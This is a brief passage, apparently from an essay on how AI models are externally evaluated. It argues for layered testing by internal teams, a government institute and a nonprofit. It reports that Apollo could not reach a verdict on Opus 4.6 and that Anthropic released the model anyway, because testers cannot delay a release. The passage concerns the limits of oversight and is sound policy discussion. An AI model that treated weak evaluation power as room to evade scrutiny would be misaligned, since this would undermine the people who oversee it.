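It would be sensible for the internal team to find the problems, a government institute to examine the sensitive ones, and a nonprofit to publish its own views. Each would need to be able to say that it had not seen enough evidence to reach a verdict. Unlike the Nimrod's independent adviser, Apollo said this when it tested Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the model anyway, because a tester has no power to delay a release by withholding its verdict.
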